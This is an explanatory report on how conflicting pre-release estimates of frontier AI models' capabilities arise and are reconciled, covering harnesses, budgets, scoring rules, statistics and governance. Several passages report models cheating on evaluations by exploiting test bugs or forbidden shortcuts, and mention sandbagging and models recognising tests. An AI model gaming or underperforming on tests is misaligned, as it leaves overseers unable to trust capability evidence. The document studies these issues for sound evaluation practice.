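# Reconciling conflicting estimates of a frontier AI model's capabilities before release

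## What a capability estimate is and what is decided on it

A capability estimate is a judgement of what an AI model can do, based on tests and other evidence and stated with its uncertainty. Companies that build the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, make these estimates before they release a new one. They focus on abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that needs no human researchers. Hired outside groups and government institutes often test the same model and sometimes reach different estimates. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model when the estimates conflict.

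### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month. Its safety policy sets a capability threshold for cyberattack, a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring, access limits and security measures that a developer applies to a model. The model reaches this threshold if, working alone, it breaks into a well-defended company network in at least half of its attempts, a job that takes a skilled human about 40 hours. Specialists would express this threshold as a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

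The developer's staff run an evaluation, which is a test or set of tests that supplies evidence for a capability estimate. They build ten practice networks, each about 40 hours' work for a human, and give the model one attempt at each. It fails all ten. An outside evaluator then tests the same model on the same ten networks and gets six successes.

Nobody cheated. The outside team had put more work into elicitation, the business of drawing out the best performance a model can give, and most of that work went into the harness: the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and instructions during a task. In the developer's harness the model kept losing passwords it had found hours earlier. In the evaluator's it had a file for notes. (Harnesses are only one of several reasons why results like these diverge.)

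### From a test result to a threshold judgement

To turn a test result of six out of ten into a capability estimate, someone has to judge how closely the ten networks resemble real ones, how much further a determined attacker could push the model, and how much of the score was luck. Allowing only for luck, and assuming the attempts are independent, six successes in ten are consistent at the usual 95% level with any true success rate between about 26% and 88%. The 50% threshold is well inside that range, so even the more alarming of the two results doesn't establish which side of the threshold the model is on.

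*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some standard ways for developers to make this step. The cheapest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can often stop there. A developer can also test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe stands between a novice and serious harm, such as competence in a wet lab. The most expensive way is to simulate the threat itself, for example by having novices work through the core steps of an attack with and without the model and measuring how much it helps. The ten practice networks are roughly this last kind of test, although the Forum concedes that the line between bottleneck tests and simulations is blurry in practice.

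A threshold judgement then compares the estimate with a threshold set in advance, and the wording of that threshold can matter as much as the measurement. For example, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second option requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

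"Double" here means two years' progress in one year. Because the gains multiply, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in the effective scale of training, doubling the pace brings an 81-fold improvement, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two evaluators could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

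### Failing to find a capability and ruling it out

The developer in the invented case saw no successful break-in. To rule out the capability, it would have to show with stated confidence that the model is below the threshold. On arithmetic alone it has nearly done so, because a model that truly succeeded half the time would fail ten times in a row only about one time in a thousand. But this calculation applies only to the model in that harness and with that much effort, and the same model produced the six successes.

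The level of the threshold also affects how much a test result shows. A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the developer had set its threshold there, ten failures would have been very weak evidence that the model was below it, since a model with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

A low score can also mislead if the model refused to engage with the questions or was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. It also reports that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not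 rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not require a demonstration of that ability before adding the safeguards.

Anthropic has moved the same way. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. By February 2026 that case had become hard to make for automated research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had committed to one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Doing this extra work whichever way the judgement falls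 seems sensible when one doesn't fully trust the judgement.

### What a developer can decide

Early safety policies made decisions seem to follow automatically from capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version of Anthropic's policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy is looser. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits to delay only in certain situations, chiefly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. It may still pause in other cases.

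A developer has other options besides fully releasing a model or withholding it. The developer in the invented case could release the model with filters that block requests for help with attacks. It could give the unfiltered version only to security firms it has vetted, much as Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Or it could delay the release for a few weeks and repeat its own tests in the evaluator's harness.

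The company could also keep the model for internal use only. Companies do hold models back, at least for a time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors.) How much this reduces the risk depends on the danger. Keeping a model in-house removes most of the risk that a customer will use it to attack somebody, unless someone steals it. It does little about the risk from automated research, which happens inside the company, so Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models deployed only internally.

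### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies need to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Separately from these reports, the officer approves the relevant deployment decisions, and the company publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

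Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattack, so the invented dispute would not reach these people as a threshold question. Its thresholds cover two grades of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Other developers assign the decision to different bodies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework assigns approval of the company's response to internal governance councils once a model reaches an alert threshold. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. In all four companies, insiders make the decision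 and outside evaluators at most advise. Such frameworks change fast (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so the 2025 texts are a better guide to this general arrangement than to the current rules.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not tell from the documents who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. The scores measure written policies, and a company's actual process may be more or less careful.

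Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no rule for what these decision-makers should do when the evidence conflicts. Outside reviewers must state whether they disagree with the risk report's key claims, and why, and the company asks them to do so publicly. But the policy does not require the chief executive or the officer to answer the objection, run further tests or lean towards the more cautious estimate. Reviewers also receive the report only after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's own. The terms of access also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

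For the rest of the industry, the evidence is indirect. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development. A company that keeps this much discretion over a pause has probably not committed to a way of weighing two conflicting estimates, but that is an inference.

### Disagreeing about capability and disagreeing about risk

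Two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether to release it. In the invented case, suppose the developer accepts the outside result in full. One executive thinks the filters will stop nearly all misuse and that network defenders will gain more from the model than attackers will. Another thinks no commercial gain justifies even a small chance of a crippling attack. More testing of the model's abilities won't settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk is acceptable and partly about how well the filters work.

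It would help if companies said in advance how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% on defining this, using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of anything measurable. When the tolerance is unstated, people can easily mistake an argument about risk for one about capability. They have a reason to argue for a lower capability estimate if they want to release the model, and a higher one if they don't.

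The reverse also happens. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the automated-research threshold. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, examined the claim with extensive access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

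METR's wider investigation shows how such a difference can persist. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's best guess was that, as of October, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The policy uses a slightly different baseline, but its threshold is also a doubling, so a reader can accept METR's range and still place Anthropic on either side of the threshold. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

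Days later Anthropic changed its position, and the change shows how much a conclusion can depend on what is being estimated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in a stock-market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy refers to a doubling that the company may "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold before any model it has tested does.

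### Five views on what to do

People who have faced or studied conflicting estimates tend to favour one of five responses, though few hold any of them in pure form. Some think the organisation should explain the difference before it decides, which is called reconciliation and need not end in agreement. Others would combine the estimates into one by a stated formula, which is called pooling, and then weigh the harm of being wrong in either direction. A more cautious group would act on the highest credible estimate, because a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. A fourth group would give the decision-maker the rival estimates and the reasons for any dissent. A fifth would leave the judgement to an outside body, because they think a developer should not settle a dispute over its own product.

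## Why evaluations of one model give different answers

In the invented case, the developer's ten failures and the outside team's six successes came from different harnesses. Results of real evaluations also differ for other reasons. Two teams may have answered different questions, tested different versions of the model, given it different budgets or scored its attempts by different rules. Some tasks may have been faulty, the model may have seen the answers in training, or the gap may be due to chance. The teams may also agree on the result but interpret it differently.

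An investigator should start with the causes that are quickest to check. Reading two reports side by side often shows that the teams asked different questions or tested different versions of the model, in which case nobody needs to rerun anything. Repeating a test in the other team's harness, or with ten times the budget, can take weeks. Checking whether chance explains the difference takes minutes, but the result doesn't mean much until both teams have run the same test and scored it the same way.

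### A different question

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Yet in its risk report a month earlier, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In July Anthropic had also judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

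The 26% is a share of work, whereas the threshold concerns the speed of progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the 26%, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the "leads" level, a person sets the task in broad terms and monitors the model, which does most of the work. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its work had reached that level.

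The two figures can both be right. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Anthropic would also have to do the rest of the work about 1.5 times as fast. This calculation is crude because the 26% is a share of work, not time, AI also helps with much of the remaining work, and experiments have to wait for computing power however fast anyone writes the code. Still, there is no reason to expect one figure to predict the other.

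Evaluations of one model can also give different answers because they are designed to support different claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) separates three kinds of claim. A test of maximum capability is meant to show whether a model can do something at all, so the evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, meaning the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. A controlled comparison is meant to show which of several models does better, so the evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring and budget and runs every model in the same harness or the same small set of harnesses. In a test of safeguards, the evaluator tries to get past the filters and monitoring, using the strongest attack that an adversary with stated skills and resources could mount.

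People can easily misuse a score from one of these tests as evidence for another. For example, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explains that it runs every model on the benchmark's 731 coding tasks through one plain command-line harness with no special tools. This keeps the conditions equal, but the scores don't necessarily show the most these models can do. Likewise, a model whose safeguards withstand every attack may still be able to do great harm if someone steals it.

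Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold normally requires a test of its maximum capability. If the developer ran a controlled comparison and the outside group tried to get the best performance it could from the model, the investigator may not need to look further, since the lower score doesn't contradict the higher one.

### A different version or safeguard setting

Two teams can also test different versions of a model under the same name. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint (the saved state of the model at the end of training) and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Models with safeguards refuse some tasks. If a model refuses a fifth of the tasks and the evaluator counts refusals as failures, its score can drop by up to 20 percentage points even though its capabilities are unchanged. OpenAI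 advises evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals.

Settings can differ even within one company's announcement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of the new figures, for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially. The mathematics benchmark score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run.

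The connection between evaluator and model can substantially lower a model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running several openly available models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, through different companies that host them. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others, according to the chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, while others sent back empty answers or cut them off early. Epoch deliberately scored these errors as failures for this experiment, which it does not normally do in its published results, so a careful evaluator would see a smaller gap.

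Before release, a frontier model usually has only one host, its developer, so evaluators avoid most problems caused by differences between hosts. But a setting can still fail to reach the model without the evaluator noticing. Epoch found that the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120B never reached one host, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who requested high effort through that connection would have reported a high-effort result even though the setting was never applied.

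### A different harness

The largest recent score gap caused by a difference in harness is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses and got best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

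The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which every company's models get the same minimal interface and each model selects which notes to carry forward. The higher one came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the first.

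OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, explains why these features matter so much. Two OpenAI staff members looked through the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done surprisingly badly. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to make sense of the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own products, but ARC Prize's own run of Astra two months later supports the same conclusion.

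ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it thinks they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is meant for controlled comparisons, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8% on the same set of games. Many outlets, including TNW by its own admission, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do because, as TNW also points out, the features behind it are documented and available to any software developer.

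Most harness effects are smaller. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix, by up to 11 percentage points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, moved by up to 15. Even an 11-point change could move a model across a threshold.

Evaluators should not necessarily keep adjusting the harness until the score stops rising. Epoch warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning it to the test, and a harness tuned to the test may do little for the model elsewhere. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a sensible precaution. METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks and only then runs the model on a separate, larger set.

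### A different budget

Evaluators also limit how long a model may work on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raised that cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher cap.

If a model's score is still rising as its token budget grows, the score is a lower bound on its capability. Suppose a model breaks into 30% of practice networks with 10 million tokens and 45% with 100 million, and the score is still rising. An attacker who can pay for a billion tokens should do at least as well as 45%, because he can always stop at 100 million, and will probably do better. The test therefore shows that the model exceeds a 40% threshold, but the developer cannot use it to rule out that the model would exceed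 a 60% threshold with more tokens. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as performance under that harness and budget and state that it is only a lower-bound estimate. This reasoning assumes that the successes are genuine, because cheating or leaked answers can push a score above the model's real capability at any budget.

The number of attempts is another kind of budget. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker who keeps trying will pay about $2,500 per success on average, which is not much for a criminal gang. This works only if the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded and the failures don't alert anybody, but both are sometimes true. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. It also warns that an unrealistically generous budget in tests of safeguards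 can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

The effects of budget and harness are hard to separate. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the harness with OpenAI's features, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. More effort did not always raise the cost or the score. The maximum-effort run in the Standard harness was the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000, and the model scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. An investigator who varied only the reasoning effort would reach opposite conclusions about its importance depending on which harness they used.

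### A different scoring rule

Two teams can run a model in the same way, see the same behavior and still report different scores, usually because they give different credit to attempts in which the model cheats. A model cheats when it passes a task by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method that the instructions forbid.

METR's time horizons are especially sensitive to this decision. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each six times. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled human, then fits a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as length increases. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In simplified form, the model's odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets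 how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 11-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of 11 hours. If a reviewer reclassifies some attempts so that success on the 11-hour tasks rises to 65%, and nothing else changes, the curve of success against task length becomes flatter and the time horizon jumps to about 76 hours. This curve, drawn through two invented points, is much cruder than METR's, but METR's has the same weakness at the long end, where few tasks constrain it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite introduced in January has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

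OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a fairly mild example. According to OpenAI, the model's time horizon was first estimated at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped crediting those runs.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a number at all. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It worked out the time horizon under three scoring rules, with these results:

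| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is between five and six years of full-time work.

None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, so METR's standard rule can understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and perhaps a relevant one for a cyberattack threshold. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the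 tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with different instructions might have found less cheating in the same model.

METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It then compared Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

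This evidence is weaker than a good measurement. The benchmark scores came from the developer, which also had to approve METR's post before publication, and arguing from the trend means assuming that the new model follows it. But METR was judging whether the model met a very high threshold. A model could plausibly complete half of all well-specified 71-hour software tasks and still be unable to run a research programme without people, so METR could reach its conclusion without choosing between 11 hours and 71. The figure of over 270 hours would have been harder to reconcile with that conclusion, and METR relied on its view that the test suite cannot measure anything that long.

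### Faulty or leaked tasks

Sometimes the test itself is broken. IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that a developer then noticed that the test environment contained the complete history of each software project, including changes made after the bug report. The model had been reading the human programmers' solutions. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI prevents this in its own version of the test by deleting all later history and cutting off network access. Two evaluators could therefore run the same 500 tasks and get different scores because the model could read the solutions in only one of the test environments.

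Leaks through training are harder to fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce original human-written fixes from the benchmark. This sort of leak doesn't necessarily make evaluators disagree, because if the model has memorised the answers, everyone who runs the test may get the same inflated score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The investigator should therefore ask for results on private or newly written tasks even when two scores match. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can recite details of a task that the test hasn't shown it.

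Faults can lower scores as well. Some tasks have missing files or unclear instructions, and in others the automatic scorer rejects correct answers. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also added long tasks and moved to different software for running the tests. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and all 14 estimates changed somewhat. A difference between a time horizon from the old suite and one from the new therefore partly reflects differences between the suites.

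Missing tasks are a milder problem, and simple arithmetic can limit how much they could change a score. Technical trouble meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 must be between about 67% and 71%, however it does on the other 23. If another team reports 60%, the missing problems cannot explain the gap.

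Comparing the two sets of results task by task is the quickest way to find faults of any kind. If the whole gap comes from a dozen tasks, someone can read their transcripts in an afternoon.

### Chance

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so some difference between two scores is normal. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the scores differ by more than about twice that, chance is an unlikely explanation.

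Two evaluations of a model might give scores of 57% and 72% on 500 tasks, a 15-point gap as large as the biggest one Epoch AI found between scaffolds. The standard errors are about 2.2 and 2.0 percentage points, which combine to 3.0, so the gap is about five combined standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons, so the investigator should look for another cause.

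Small tests give less clear answers. Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. That gap is only 1.4 combined standard errors, and some gap is expected between the highest and lowest of several scores. Epoch reported that the differences were not statistically significant, and it saw as much variation when it reran the test without changing anything. The Decoder's article on this work left that out and presented the spread as the effect of different configurations.

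Published standard errors make it easier to check whether a gap between two scores is larger than chance would explain. R&D World reports Anthropic's figures for a benchmark of scientific research tasks, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor 24.7%, a gap of more than four combined standard errors. Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, a gap of little more than one combined standard error, so the test doesn't clearly show which of those two is better.

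With only a handful of tasks, it is safer to count the possible outcomes than to use standard errors. In the invented case, the two teams made ten attempts each, and all six successes came in the outside evaluator's harness. If the harness made no difference, all six would land on that side by chance about once in 185 times. Ten tasks each were too few to place the model above or below its threshold, but enough to show that the two set-ups differed.

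The formula for standard errors treats the two scores as coming from separate samples of tasks. When both teams use the same tasks, as in the invented case, the scores share some variation, which usually cancels out in the difference between them. Comparing the results task by task will then often detect a smaller gap than the formula can.

A confidence interval also accounts only for chance variation in the tasks and runs. It is calculated for one scoring rule, harness and budget, so repeating the test with the same setup wouldn't show how much those choices affect the estimate. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard scoring rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the estimates under the other two rules, 71 and over 270 hours, both fall outside it.

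### A different reading of the same result

When all these checks find nothing, the two sides may be drawing different conclusions from the same data. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published an analysis of its models' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. How much progress had sped up depended on where one split the trend line. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) with the split at Opus 4.6, the next model.

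Both calculations are correct. The later split leaves only about two months of data after it, from February 5 to April 7, so the slope depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score. The earlier split gives a steadier estimate but would make any change that began with Opus 4.6 harder to see. Agreement that progress had sped up would not have settled the cause, which matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration due to AI. Anthropic accepted that the gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to other factors, so it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

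Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how much a staff survey showed. In its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic's case about automated research relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not dispute the answers, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) treated the survey as little evidence, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

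## The case for explaining the difference before deciding

Two conflicting results can call for opposite decisions, depending on why they conflict. In the invented case, the developer's ten attempts all failed and the outside evaluator's succeeded six times. If the difference comes from a file for notes, any competent attacker can add one, and the developer should plan for a model that often succeeds. If the outside team had instead accidentally left the passwords in its copy of the networks, the six successes would mean very little. An executive who decides without finding out which explanation is true will be right only by luck.

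Averaging the two estimates doesn't help, because it gives a success rate of 30%, which neither explanation predicts. If the notes file is the cause of the gap, attackers with one will succeed far more than 30% of the time, and those without one will hardly ever succeed.

When two careful evaluators disagree by more than chance can explain, at least one has misunderstood something, even if only what the other team claimed. People who favour reconciliation want to find the misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. Hardly anyone defends this as a rule for every dispute, and the view is easier to infer from what people have done. In 1960, for instance, the director of the CIA ordered US agencies to re-examine their evidence on Soviet missiles together and resolve their differences.

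### A step-by-step procedure

Practices from measurement science, psychology and government testing of AI combine into a fairly natural procedure. The two teams agree on a deadline before they start, and on what the developer will do if the deadline passes without an explanation. They then work through five steps:

1. Each team writes down exactly what it claims, including the version of the model, the harness, the budget and the scoring rule. The developer may find it has claimed only that the model fails in a harness without notes, which the outside team never denied.
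2. The teams exchange their settings and full transcripts as well as their scores. The developer's transcripts would show the model losing passwords it had already found.
3. Each team states what result would change its mind. The developer might agree to drop its estimate if its own staff get at least four successes in the outside harness. The outside team might agree to drop its own if a third person finds leaked passwords in the six successful transcripts. People can explain away almost any result once they have seen it, so they need to do this before they rerun anything.
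4. Each team repeats the test in the other's set-up. If the successes appear wherever the outside harness is, something in that harness is responsible. If the developer's staff still get none, the cause is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the version of the model.
5. The teams change one factor at a time. They add a notes file to the developer's harness and leave everything else alone, then take the file away from the outside harness.

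Changing one factor at a time can mislead when factors interact. The notes file might help only a model that has enough tokens to read it back. Adding the file to a harness with a small token budget would then have no effect, and the teams might wrongly dismiss it. Testing the file in both harnesses guards against this. Testing every combination would be safer still, but five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, while starting from one harness and changing each factor once takes only six set-ups.

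Explaining the difference also takes many attempts. The teams need about 40 independent attempts in each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 95% confidence level. Six set-ups would take about 250 attempts. Ten attempts per set-up were enough to show a difference in the invented case only because the gap was so large.

### How measurement laboratories compare results

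Laboratories that calibrate weights or test drinking water regularly check their results against one another. A coordinating laboratory picks a stable object, such as a metal weight, and sends it to each participant in turn. Each laboratory measures it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. The coordinator usually measures the object again at the end to check that it hasn't changed. For something like water, the coordinator divides one batch into portions as close to identical as possible.

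The coordinator commonly judges a result by subtracting a reference value from the laboratory's value and dividing the difference by √(*u*² + *r*²), where *u* and *r* are the 95% uncertainties of the laboratory's value and the reference value. A score above 1 or below −1 is a warning. Suppose a laboratory's value for a weight is 0.9 milligrams above the reference, with uncertainties of 0.4 milligrams for the laboratory and 0.3 for the reference. The combined uncertainty is 0.5 milligrams, so the score is 1.8. The laboratory has either made an error or underestimated its uncertainty, and it should look for the cause.

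Specialists in this field also distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement in the same way. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories make the measurement with their own staff and equipment, and this agreement is usually worse. The confidence intervals that AI evaluators report normally cover only repeatability.

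An openly available AI model makes a very good shared sample because every laboratory can have an identical copy. Two evaluators could compare harnesses on an older open model months before a release. If the outside team got twice as many successes from that model, both teams would expect a gap on the new one and know roughly how large it would be. A reference value is much harder to find, since nobody knows a model's true success rate against real targets. The methods are also less settled than in metrology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes it to the pace of technological change.

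### Joint tests by government institutes

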